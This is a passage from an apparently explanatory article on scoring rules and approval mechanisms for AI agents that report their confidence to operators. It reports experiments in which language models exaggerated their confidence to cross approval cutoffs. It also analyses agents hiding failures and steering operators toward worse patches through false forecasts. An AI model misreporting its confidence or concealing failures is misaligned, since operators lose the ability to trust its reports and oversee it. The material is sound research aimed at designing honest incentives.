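| 0.16 | 0.4 | 40% | 60% |

An operator can see the cluster before any outcomes come in. An honest agent that rounds its reports would also produce one, so the cluster doesn't prove exaggeration. Outcomes can distinguish the two, because about 80% of the honest agent's patches would work and a smaller share of the exaggerating agent's would. The smaller the exaggeration, the more outcomes the operator needs.

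A coarser check, such as whether 80% of the unreviewed patches work, can miss the problem. With a stake of 0.04 and evenly spread beliefs, the operator approves every patch that the AI believes has at least a 0.6 chance of working, and 80% of those patches work. The check would find nothing wrong, even though 90% of the approved patches would work if the AI reported honestly.

The formulas describe an agent that finds the best possible report, but training might not find it. Under a linear approval rule, reporting slightly more than p always raises the expected reward, so any method that improves the reward in small steps will move away from honesty. Under a threshold of 0.8, an agent that believes 0.7 lowers its expected reward by reporting 0.72 or 0.75, and training can only find the gain once the agent tries 0.8. Lovén and colleagues prove that policy gradient, a standard training method,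 still pushes the average report upwards from honesty if the agent's reports vary randomly around that average in a symmetric, bell-shaped way, because some of them land above the threshold. They also give examples with lopsided variation where the push is zero or downwards.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The paper takes its title from a three-way impossibility. Lovén and colleagues define three goals for an agent:

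- Helpfulness is highest when the agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- Calibration is highest when the report equals the belief on every task.
- Autonomy is highest when the operator approves every report.

By the theorem, no agent can reach all three maxima if, on some fraction of tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. If an approval rule has no sharp threshold, the lowest report with at least an even chance of approval serves as the threshold.

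On one of those tasks, maximum helpfulness requires the agent to choose an action with, say, a 0.7 chance of success, and maximum calibration requires it to report 0.7. The operator approves only reports of 0.8 or more, so autonomy is below its maximum. This argument doesn't depend on incentives, and its conclusion nearly restates what a threshold is for. The exaggeration formulas are more informative because they show which goal the agent will sacrifice, and how much.

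Under a sharp threshold, an agent can reach any two of the maxima. It can choose the best action, report honestly and accept refusals. It can choose the best action and exaggerate when necessary to get approval. Or it can report honestly and always get approval by attempting only what it is likely to do well, such as a one-line fix in place of a full repair. This last option works only if every task has a version that the agent can complete with a probability of at least 0.8.

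Helpfulness here counts the action the agent chooses, even if the operator refuses it, so an agent that asks permission can have a perfect helpfulness score while many patches are never applied. Calibration is also defined more strictly than usual. The usual test compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, so an agent whose patches work 85% of the time can pass by reporting 0.85 for every patch, and it gets approval every time. The impossibility disappears under that weaker definition, but the reports no longer help the operator tell good patches from bad ones.

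The exaggeration formulas apply when the agent always attempts the most rewarding action. An agent whose true estimate is 0.65 gains 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175 by exaggerating. If it could switch to a safer version of the task with half the reward, it would gain 0.02 without lying. The Brier score makes the safer version more attractive still, because an honest forecaster scores higher on predictable outcomes. An approval threshold can therefore lead an agent to choose safer, less rewarding tasks instead of exaggerating its confidence.

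### Setting the threshold above the break-even point

An operator who knows the stake s can correct for the exaggeration by raising the threshold. Suppose a patch is worth approving if its chance of working is at least c. With the threshold at c, agents find it worthwhile to exaggerate their way to approval even when they believe the chance is as low as c − √s. With the threshold at c + √s, an agent that believes the chance is exactly c is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Agents with higher beliefs get approval, and agents with lower beliefs don't find exaggerating worthwhile.

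For an operator with c = 0.6 and a stake of 0.04, the right threshold is 0.8. In the worked example, that operator then approves exactly the patches it would approve if it could read the agent's beliefs. No other rule can do better, which is why Lovén and colleagues find a sharp threshold best for the overseer. A linear rule with q(r) = r would approve 32% of patches with a 0.3 chance of working and refuse 8% of those with a 0.9 chance. The best approval rule for the operator therefore also gives the agent a reason to exaggerate.

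Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, extend this result from the Brier score to every strictly proper score, with a different formula for the threshold. The threshold does not depend on how common each belief is. They also show that the chance of approval doesn't need to jump suddenly. In the example, it could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8, and the same agents would get approval. If the line is slightly less steep, the operator's loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

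The adjustment has a limit, because no agent can report a probability above 1. If the operator's break-even point is 0.8 and the stake is 0.04, the threshold must be exactly 1, and every agent that believes 0.8 or more will claim to be certain. If the stake is 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.7 will also claim certainty, and no threshold can exclude them. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the operator can restore the cutoff at 0.8 by approving claims of certainty only some of the time. Here it would approve 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of them, and so reject more than half of the good patches. The log score avoids this limit, because an agent that claims certainty without being certain faces an infinite expected penalty.

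The operator must also know the stake. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 0.8 because it believes the stake is 0.04. If the stake is actually 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 will get approval. If it is actually 0.01, agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 will be refused even though they deserve approval. Knowing the weights isn't enough, because the stake is also proportional to the task reward. A single threshold will therefore be too high for some tasks or too low for others.

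Lovén and Tarkoma argue that exaggeration is harmless if people use the report only to decide on approval. It does harm if a doctor uses the same number to decide which patient to see first, someone averages it with other forecasts, or an insurer uses it to set a premium.

### Experiments with language models

Lovén and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, using 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. They generated 32 answers to each task in each of five runs. They could not use the model's stated confidence, because in an earlier attempt it was 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest. For the report, they instead used the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model had assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.

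Lovén and colleagues used Best-of-N sampling instead of training the model. A program that knew which answers were correct took N of the model's answers to a task, gave each a Brier score plus a bonus if its confidence reached the threshold, and kept the answer with the highest total. They tried six values of N from 1 to 32, six bonuses from 0 to 4, three thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and five random seeds, or 540 configurations. On more than 70 of the 100 tasks, the model's success rate in separate trials was below the threshold.

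All five predictions passed their statistical tests:

- Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers improved the average Brier score from about −0.55 to −0.27. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations) was 1.31.
- With 32 answers, a bonus of 4 lowered the score to about −0.39, with an effect size of 1.10.
- Exaggeration on hard tasks tended to rise with the bonus.
- Reports clustered at the threshold. On hard tasks with a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when the program had only one answer to choose from.
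- Exaggeration was much greater on hard tasks than on easy ones, with an effect size of 5.35.

The cluster is the strongest evidence because it disappeared when the program chose answers at random, with the share between 0.7 and 0.8 at 19.2%. The difference between hard and easy tasks is much weaker evidence, despite its very large effect size. The effect size was even larger under random choice, at 6.47, so the difference reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and add that counting each answer separately inflates the effect size.

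Exaggeration stopped rising once the bonus reached 1, as the payoff implies. Two Brier scores can differ by at most 1, so a larger bonus always outweighs any loss in score. Even the smallest positive bonus tested, 0.25, is enough to offset the penalty for an exaggeration of 0.5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about small stakes like the 0.04 in the worked example.

Lovén and colleagues repeated all 540 configurations with two other open models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, and every prediction passed again. The effect of the bonus on the Brier score was 0.76 standard deviations for gemma2:9b and 1.06 for yi:9b. The trend in exaggeration was the weakest result for both models. The researchers had revised the tests for two predictions after first setting them, and they published both versions.

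Selecting real answers by this payoff produced the predicted pattern. These results don't establish whether a model would learn to exaggerate in training, which Lovén and colleagues leave to future work.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models exaggerate their confidence when told what they stand to gain. Six agents, built on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each produced material for 200 web-search queries. A coordinator used the contributions of the two agents with the highest stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues kept each agent's contribution and original confidence unchanged, described a payoff, and asked the agent for its confidence again.

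When the payoff depended only on selection, the agents' average confidence was 0.218 higher than when they restated it, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cutoff did so. When the payoff also included a Brier score, the increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The score discouraged large exaggerations more than the small ones that were enough to get selected, as the formula predicts.

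### Heavier scores, separate reporters and enforced rules

The simplest remedy is to give calibration more weight. The range of exaggeration shrinks slowly, however, because it depends on the square root of the stake. Quadrupling the weight reduces the stake from 0.04 to 0.01 but the range only from 0.2 to 0.1. Reducing the range to 0.02 takes 100 times the original weight. No finite weight eliminates exaggeration, since an agent just below the threshold loses almost nothing by rounding up to it. More weight also strengthens the agent's preference for tasks with predictable outcomes over more useful ones.

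Boutilier suggests a version of the score that penalizes exaggeration heavily only near the threshold, because a false report matters only if it changes the decision. For the crowd of operators described earlier, this means placing more cutoffs just below 0.8.

Another remedy is to have one system act and another report. Lovén and colleagues describe a critic that estimates the chance that the actor's patch will work and is rewarded only through a proper scoring rule. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it has no reason to exaggerate. However, it must know as much about the patch as the actor does, and small errors matter more for approval than for the score. The number of wrong approvals grows in proportion to the error, while the loss of score grows with its square. A critic whose estimates are typically off by 0.05 loses only about 0.0025 in Brier score, but it will let through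 many patches whose true chance of working is between 0.75 and 0.8. The developer must also keep the critic's reward separate from the actor's, or the critic will again benefit from approval.

Lovén and colleagues also propose commitment, in which the operator fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent must pass everything else, including anything it believes is below the threshold, to a competent person or a stronger model. The difficult tasks still get done, but they take up the reviewers' time, and the benefit is lost if the reviewers approve everything without looking.

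The harder part is making the agent report honestly under this arrangement. Lovén and colleagues assume a verifier that blocks any departure from the rules, but such a verifier would have to recognise a false report, which is the operator's original problem. Letting the agent commit in advance to a reporting policy of its own choice would not help either, because, as Lovén and Tarkoma point out, it would choose to exaggerate.

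### Deducting the value of approval

Boutilier's main proposal is to start with a strictly proper score and subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In the earlier example of the mayor and the weather forecaster, the mayor would deduct the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony took place in the banquet hall. The coding agent would lose 0.04 points whenever the operator approved its patch. The deduction cancels the gain, leaving an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal for a forecaster with a stake in the decision must have this form.

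The principal can publish the score and promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whatever decision it makes, without announcing the threshold. Boutilier notes that without the deduction, hiding the threshold or adding randomness to the decision reduces exaggeration but does not generally eliminate it. For example, if the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the approval rule becomes the linear one, and reports are still 0.02 too high.

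A forecaster may expect to end up worse off after this deduction than if it had stayed silent. To persuade human experts to take part, the principal may have to pay them an extra amount as large as the most they could gain from one decision over another. A developer who trains an AI system can require it to report. But the deduction has to be part of the reward during training, because the operator can't deduct anything from a deployed agent whose reward is already fixed. Lovén and Tarkoma add that if the operator can raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration, the deduction makes the reports honest without improving any approval decision.

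Errors in the deduction bring back some of the misreporting. If the true stake is 0.04 and the operator deducts 0.03, the remaining quarter of the stake is enough to make agents with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 exaggerate, which is half the original range. If the operator deducts 0.05, approval becomes a net loss for the agent, and agents with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 report just under 0.8 to avoid it. Boutilier proves that if the principal knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying.

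Zhou and colleagues built a version of this scheme for groups of language-model agents that compete for a limited number of places. They call it audited pivot scoring. Each agent's payment has four parts:

1. The platform deducts the benefit the agent gets from selection.
2. It charges the agent for the harm its selection does to the others, according to their reports.
3. It pays the agent if it wins a place and its contribution turns out to be good.
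4. It adds a Brier score.

Suppose there are two places of equal value, and the other agents report 0.9, 0.7 and lower. An agent believes its own contribution has a 0.6 chance of being good. If it reports 0.8, it takes the place of the agent that reported 0.7 and is charged 0.7. It expects to earn only 0.6 from its contribution, so it expects to lose 0.1, plus the Brier penalty for exaggerating. Boutilier's rule would impose only the Brier penalty.

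The platform audits a random sample of contributions to find out whether they were good, including some from agents that did not win a place. If it audits one in ten, it multiplies the outcome-based payments by ten, which leaves the average payments unchanged. This makes up for the missing outcomes but makes payments vary much more. At that audit rate, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as high in a database-repair task. More than half the rounds had no audit.

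In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report but didn't identify the best one. Under a Brier score alone, 75.3% of the agents crossed the cutoff. Boutilier's rule reduced this to 2.1%, and audited pivot scoring to 0.8%. However, the coordinator made the same selection as it would have with the original confidences on 92.5% of queries under Boutilier's rule, compared with 85.5% under audited pivot scoring. Both rules make honesty the best policy when payoffs are calculated exactly, so the extra charge is useful mainly as protection against errors.

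That protection was substantial in simulations. When Zhou and colleagues added noise to the agents' calculations, the share of reports that wrongly changed the selection was 18.6% under Boutilier's rule and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. When the estimated benefit of selection was off by 5%, the coordinator made the right selection 46.5% of the time under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under Boutilier's rule. Both figures are low for such a small error. The guarantee doesn't cover stakes that the platform doesn't know about.

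### Making failure expensive

In all these schemes, the agent wants approval regardless of what it believes. An operator can instead change the reward so that the agent wants approval only when the operator wants to give it. Boutilier observes that no compensation is needed if the forecaster always prefers the decision that the principal would make.

It isn't enough to pay the agent only for success. If a working patch earns 1 and a broken one earns nothing, acting has an expected value of p, which is positive for any belief above zero, so the agent still gains by exaggerating. Failure has to cost something. Let c be the approval threshold, and suppose the agent gains 1 if it acts and succeeds, loses c/(1 − c) if it acts and fails, and gets 0 if it doesn't act. Acting then has an expected value of

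p − (1 − p)c/(1 − c) = (p − c)/(1 − c),

which is zero at p = c. With a threshold of 0.8, a failure costs 4. An agent that believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.5 by acting, and one that believes 0.9 expects to gain 0.5. An honest report gets each of them the decision it prefers. The three-way impossibility still holds, since the operator refuses some patches, but the agent no longer gains from avoiding a refusal.

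This reward equals the operator's profit from section two, x − c, divided by 1 − c. With a fixed threshold, it is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Adding a Brier score makes it strictly proper, but the operator then needs outcomes for refused patches too.

A small leftover stake affects this scheme less than it affects a Brier score alone. If the agent gains an extra 0.1 from acting, whatever the result, its break-even point falls only from 0.8 to 0.78. Under a Brier score of weight 1 with no penalty for failure, the same stake would lead agents with beliefs as low as 0.48 to report 0.8.

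High thresholds require severe penalties for failure. At a threshold of 0.99, the penalty must be 99 times the reward for success, and such rare, large losses make training noisy. A developer who caps the penalty at 10 times the reward to avoid this lowers the agent's break-even point to 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent then has a reason to exaggerate any belief between 0.91 and 0.99.

The agent also has to actually receive the penalty when it fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, but half of all failures go unnoticed and earn the reward for success. If the agent believes it will succeed with probability p, its expected value from acting is p − 1.5(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.6. An agent that can hide its failures would exaggerate when its belief is between 0.6 and 0.8, the same range as in the original example, and the penalty gives it a reason to hide them.

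## Scoring forecasts that decide which action is taken

Suppose the coding agent has written two patches for the same bug, A and B, and the operator can deploy only one. The agent reports a chance of success for each, and the operator deploys the patch with the higher report. The operator is using a decision rule, which is a procedure that turns reports about several actions into a choice, or into a chance of choosing each. The operator then sees whether the deployed patch works, but never learns whether the other would have worked.

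Suppose the agent believes that patch A works with probability 0.6 and patch B with probability 0.1, and its reward is the negative Brier score of its report on the deployed patch. If it reports honestly, the operator deploys A and the agent's expected reward is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the operator deploys B and the expected reward is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09. The agent gains by steering the operator to a patch that will probably fail, because that patch's outcome is easier to predict.

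The operator can't detect this lie from outcomes, because the false report is about a patch that nobody runs. Patches deployed on a report of 0.1 work 10% of the time, so the agent is perfectly calibrated on every patch whose outcome the operator sees. The score alone gives the agent a motive to lie, even if it gets no kickback and has no wish for approval.

An honest report has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is higher the further p is from one half. The agent therefore prefers the worse patch whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 1. If its probabilities for the two patches are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, it prefers the worse patch in half of all decisions.

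### Scores that work when the highest report wins

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, worked out which scores avoid this failure when each action can only succeed or fail. Chen and Kash (2011) restate the conditions in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. The score must be strictly proper for the action taken, and the expected score of an honest report must rise with the chance of success. The Brier score fails the second condition because the expected score of an honest report, −p(1 − p), falls as the chance of success p rises from 0 to one half.

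Adding one point whenever the deployed patch works fixes this. A report of r then scores 2r − r² if the patch works and −r² if it fails, so an honest report, r = p, has an expected score of p². That is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the agent expects a higher score if the operator deploys A. A smaller bonus isn't always enough. With half a point, the expected score is p² − p/2, which falls as p rises to 0.25. If the two patches had chances of 0.2 and 0.05 of working, the expected scores would be −0.06 for the better patch and about −0.02 for the worse one.

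The algebra also shows that the plain Brier score can reward the agent for the failure of a patch it persuaded the operator to deploy. Since x is either 0 or 1, the score equals −r² + (2r − 1)x, so an agent that reports 0.1 scores 0.8 points lower if the patch works than if it fails. The bonus changes the coefficient of x from 2r − 1 to 2r, which is never negative.

With the bonus, the agent reports 0.6 for A, but it can report anything below 0.6 for B without changing its reward. Chen and Kash call such a score quasi-strictly proper, because the agent has a strict reason to be honest only about actions that the operator might take. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can do better if the operator's choice involves no chance. To see why, suppose one agent believes 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and another believes 0.6 and 0.3. Either pair of reports leads the operator to deploy A, so the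 reward for each pair depends only on what happens to A. The agents agree about A, so they must rank the two pairs in the same order and can't both strictly prefer their own honest pair.

Chen and Kash extend the method to other rules. If the operator takes the action with the highest value of h(p), where h is any strictly convex function, a score whose expected value under honest reporting is h(p) is quasi-strictly proper. In one of their examples, the operator takes the action whose probability is furthest from one half, so h(p) = (p − ½)². The plain Brier score's expected value under honest reporting is this same function minus a quarter, so it is the right score for an operator who wants the patch with the most predictable outcome.

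### Markets and baselines

An operator might consult several forecasters instead of one. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each action. The decision maker takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels all bets on the other actions. In the version Othman and Sandholm studied, each trader replaces the current forecasts with new ones. The trader then receives the score of the new forecast for the chosen action minus the score of the old one.

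Othman and Sandholm showed that no score makes honest reporting optimal in such a market when the decision maker takes the action with the highest forecast. In their example, the market forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for the first action and 0.3 for the second, while the last trader believes the chances are 0.8 and 0.75. The market uses the score with the added point for success. If the trader reports honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the trader earns nothing because its forecast hasn't changed. If the trader instead reports 0.81 for the second action, the decision maker takes that action, and the trader expects to earn 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20, for improving on the old forecast of 0.3. A later trader with the same beliefs would earn nothing by restoring 0.75, so the mistake can persist.

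The bonus for success doesn't help here because the score the market subtracts depends on which action the decision maker takes. A developer could recreate the problem with a single agent by rewarding it for beating a baseline model's forecasts. The agent would then gain by steering the operator towards whichever action the baseline had misjudged most. *Carroll Mechanisms*, a paper from January 2026, cites Othman and Sandholm's result and still describes using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

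### Trying every action and dividing by its probability

Yiling Chen and Ian Kash, working with Michael Ruberry and Victor Shnayder, found a way to get honest reports about every action. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, require the operator to take each action with some positive probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent reports a chance of success for each patch.
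2. The operator turns the reports into probabilities of deployment, d_A and d_B, both above zero.
3. The operator draws a patch with those probabilities, deploys it and sees whether it works.
4. The agent receives the Brier score of its report on that patch, divided by the probability with which the operator chose it.

Write S(r, p) for the expected Brier score of report r under belief p. The agent's expected reward is

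d_A × S(r_A, p_A)/d_A + d_B × S(r_B, p_B)/d_B = S(r_A, p_A) + S(r_B, p_B).

The probabilities of deployment cancel, so the agent expects the same reward as if the operator had tried both patches and scored both reports. The agent can still influence which patch the operator deploys, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Both parts of the remedy are necessary. The table gives the agent's expected reward in the example. In the last two columns, the operator deploys the patch with the higher report 90% of the time and the other patch 10% of the time.

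| Reports for A and B | Always deploy the higher report | Deploy it 90% of the time, plain Brier score | Deploy it 90% of the time, score divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 (honest) | −0.24 | −0.225 | −0.33 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.135 | −0.63 |

Without the division, the agent still benefits from lying, because the operator tests the false report only one time in ten. The division raises the expected penalty for a lie about A to 0.55², or about 0.30, the same as if the operator always deployed A.

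*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the operator to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know won't be graded. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the graded question's mark by its chance of being chosen, students have reason to work equally hard on all of them.

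The method also fixes decision markets, at least for traders who care only about the score of their current forecast. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the trader now expects a score of 0.2025 for correcting the second forecast to 0.75 and 0.1989 for moving it to 0.81. The operator can choose the probability of taking each action after reading the final forecasts and score accordingly, as long as the forecasters know that every action will have a probability above zero.

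Chen and colleagues prove that a market can't be strictly proper in this sense if any action ever has zero probability. There are exceptions with a single forecaster. In one that Chen and Kash describe, the operator deploys each patch with a probability proportional to the agent's report for it. The agent earns 2(r_A + r_B) − r_A² − r_B² if the deployed patch works, and −r_A² − r_B² if it doesn't. If the agent reports 0 for one patch and a positive number for the other, the operator never deploys the first, yet honest reporting is still strictly best. Large multipliers aren't needed, because the score puts less weight on patches that the operator is unlikely to deploy. Under this rule, however, the operator in the example would deploy B one time in seven. The random deployment cost described earlier works on the same principle, because it makes the chance of deploying a patch equal to the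 report.

This alternative doesn't work in markets. If the current forecasts for two actions are 0.8 and 0.7 and a trader agrees with them, the trader does best by changing both to 0.75, so the forecasts no longer show the decision maker which action is better.

### What randomising costs

Deploying B with a 10% chance lowers the operator's success rate from 0.6 to 0.55 and requires the operator to multiply B's scores by ten. Deploying B less often reduces the loss in success rate but increases the multiplier, as the table shows for an agent that reports honestly.

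| Chance of deploying B | Success rate | Multiplier on B's score | Reward if B works | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 10 | −8.1 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.595 | 100 | −81 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5995 | 1,000 | −810 | 8.1 |

The average reward is −0.33 in every row. The rising standard deviation matters because an AI system learns from individual rewards, not from their theoretical average. If the agent reports 0.2 for B instead of 0.1, its average reward falls by 0.01. With a 10% chance of deploying B, the developer must average about 6,200 decisions before the standard error is as small as that loss. With a 1% chance, it takes about 65,000 decisions. Capping the multiplier would reduce the noise, but the probabilities would no longer cancel.

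In a market with real money, large multipliers can also bankrupt the organiser. Chen and colleagues show that the worst possible loss has no limit if the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore start from a budget. Each action's minimum probability is the most the organiser could owe on it before weighting, divided by the budget. If the organiser could owe at most 0.5 points on each of five actions and has a budget of 10, each action needs a probability of at least 5%, which leaves up to 80% for the best action. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the organiser's risk to a third party.

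Such scores can work for learning systems in at least some settings. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each held part of the information relevant to a repeated choice. With these scores, the agents learned to solve the problem together.

Dividing by the probability removes the agent's interest in which action gets scored, but not any other interest in the decision. Lovén and colleagues note that randomising can't correct for a stake that is intrinsic to the agent. Suppose the agent gains an extra 0.04 whenever the operator deploys B. Reporting a higher number for B than for A raises B's chance of deployment from 10% to 90%, which is worth 0.032 to the agent. The agent loses the least expected score by reporting almost the same number for both patches, midway between its two beliefs. The loss is then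 half the square of the difference between those beliefs. With beliefs of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the loss is 0.125, so the agent stays honest. But if it believes A is better by less than about 0.25, it gains by lying. The operator would still have to deduct the stake, as in Boutilier's scheme.

### Asking only for a recommendation

Many operators won't deploy a patch they expect to fail just to keep a forecaster honest. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a principal can learn if it always follows the expert's recommendation. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal takes that action and pays the expert based on the prediction and the result.

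They prove that the principal can strictly elicit only one fact about the outcome, the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose a full fix is worth 1 to the operator, a partial fix 0.5 and no fix 0. Patch C is certain to give a partial fix. Patch D gives a full fix with probability 0.55 and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth slightly more on average. A version of the Brier score for several outcomes gives a score of twice the probability assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The agent expects a score of 1 from recommending C and 0.505 from D, so it recommends C, the worse patch.

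To keep the agent from recommending a less useful action for a higher score, the score must give honest reports the same expected reward whenever two actions have the same expected utility. Otherwise, the agent would still recommend the action with the higher expected reward if that action became slightly less useful. But a score that meets this condition can't be strictly proper, because strict propriety requires the expected reward for honest reports to be strictly convex in the agent's beliefs, and here it is constant across beliefs with the same expected utility. For example, if a full fix is worth 1, a partial fix 0.5 and no fix 0, an agent that believes a patch has equal chances of a full fix and no fix loses no expected reward by reporting a one-third chance of each of the three outcomes. The operator learns that the patch has an expected utility of 0.5, but not how risky it is.

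If a patch can only work or fail, its expected utility is its chance of success, so the operator loses nothing from this restriction. That is why Othman and Sandholm could get an exact probability for the chosen action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some edge cases, every proper score of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. For example, under the Brier score with a point added for success, an agent that reports r in effect buys 2r shares, each of which pays 1 if the patch works, for a total price of r². The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily to r as the agent buys. An agent that thinks the patch has a 0.6 chance of working buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and expects them to pay 0.72. Owning shares makes the agent want the best patch, and it reveals how likely it thinks that patch is to work because it stops buying when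 the price reaches that probability. Chen and colleagues suggest a fixed share of the profit as a simple alternative to randomising, which gives the agent the same reason to recommend the best patch but doesn't elicit the probability.

The same theory implies that when there are several experts, none may sell shares short, at least when each could have any possible information about the actions, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an action that will fail. The theory also rules out paying experts for how much they change the principal's mind. If two pieces of evidence leave an expert expecting the same utility for the principal, the expert must expect the same payment for reporting either, even if one reverses the decision and the other doesn't affect it.

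An operator concerned about risk may need guarantees that apply to the chosen action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) constructs a set of plausible outcomes for each action, with a coverage guarantee tied to the rule that selects the action. The operator then takes the action whose worst plausible outcome is best. The paper's method is a statistical way to build forecasts, so it doesn't give a self-interested forecaster a reason to be honest.

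### When a deployed agent should randomise

Chen and colleagues doubt that people would keep a promise to randomise. Their example is a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An operator can make the promise more credible by having a program draw the action and deploy it automatically. The harm from a bad draw is a harder problem. If B might destroy data worth as much as a thousand working patches, even a 0.1% chance of that outcome is an expected loss equal to the value of one working patch.

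Randomising therefore makes sense when every available action is low-stakes and reversible, and when there are enough decisions to average out the noise. This covers choosing which of two searches an agent runs first and most choices in a training environment that the developer can reset, but not changes to a live payment system. An operator that wants only the best action and its chance of success can use the share-based score and never randomise. Randomising is worthwhile when the operator also needs accurate forecasts for the rejected actions, for instance to choose a fallback. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that with several forecasters in zero-sum competition, the operator can randomise over only some of the actions and still get honest forecasts for those.

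The score, like Boutilier's deduction, has to shape the agent during training, so the developer should do most of this randomising then. The developer can still choose some actions at random after deployment to check whether the agent's reports about rejected actions are accurate. Agents that choose their own actions in training need a different arrangement, which a later section covers.

### Actions too dangerous to try

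With software, the operator can often deploy the better patch every time and observe the rejected one by running it in an isolated copy of the system. If a full test takes a lot of resources, the operator can run it on a random tenth of the rejected patches and multiply those scores by ten, as in Zhou and colleagues' audits. The multipliers are as large as before, but users never receive the worse patch.

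If the operator scores a forecast by testing the action in a copy of the real system, the agent has a reason to predict what happens in the copy. Suppose patch A has a 0.6 chance of working for real users and a 0.75 chance of passing in the copy. The agent's best report is then 0.75. This is an honest estimate of whether the patch will pass the test, but the operator needs to know whether it will work for real users. The forecast is less useful the more the copy differs from the real system.

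Scoring forecasts about past decisions has a similar weakness. An operator can do this when it knows the outcomes and the agent hasn't seen them. But if engineers tried a risky database migration only on small databases, the scores give the agent a reason to be honest about small databases and not about large ones. If the engineers had chosen at random which databases to migrate and recorded the probabilities, the operator could divide the scores by them as before, but few organisations keep such records.

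The operator could also score each forecaster against what other forecasters say, without observing any outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* discusses prediction markets that settle this way and concludes that participants report truthfully only if they start from the same prior beliefs. AI systems from different developers may not have the same priors, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

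If none of these methods is good enough, the operator can rule out the dangerous action and give up on eliciting an honest forecast for it. Chen and Kash show that scoring still elicits honest forecasts for the remaining actions if the operator excludes the others in advance and adjusts the score to match. The agent's forecast for an excluded action then affects neither the decision nor the agent's reward, so the operator has no reason to rely on it.

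The operator must not decide which actions to exclude based on the agent's own report. Suppose the operator excludes any patch the agent calls dangerous, chooses randomly among the rest, and divides the Brier score by the probability of choosing that patch. If the agent expects −0.24 from its forecast for patch A, it gains 0.24 by calling A dangerous. If the operator adds one point to every Brier score before dividing, the forecast is worth 0.76 to the agent, which then has a reason to hide a real danger. The operator therefore needs evidence of danger from a source whose reward doesn't depend on which actions remain available.

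## Scoring a forecast that changes the event it is about

In the previous section, the operator used the agent's report to choose which patch to deploy, but the report didn't change any patch's chance of working. Suppose instead that the coding agent forecasts whether a software release will be ready by Friday, and the manager assigns more engineers when the forecast is higher. If the agent reports a probability of r, the chance of finishing on time becomes 0.2 + 0.5r. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

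If the system reports a probability p, the release has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5p. A report of 0.9 is too high because it gives the release a 65% chance, and a report of 0.1 is too low because it gives the release a 25% chance. Only 0.4 is accurate, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A report that is still accurate after it influences the event is called a fixed point.

An agent that maximises its Brier score won't report 0.4. The table splits the expected score into the squared gap between the report and the resulting chance p, and the term −p(1 − p), which an ordinary forecaster can't affect.

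| Report | Resulting chance | Inaccuracy term | Unpredictability term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
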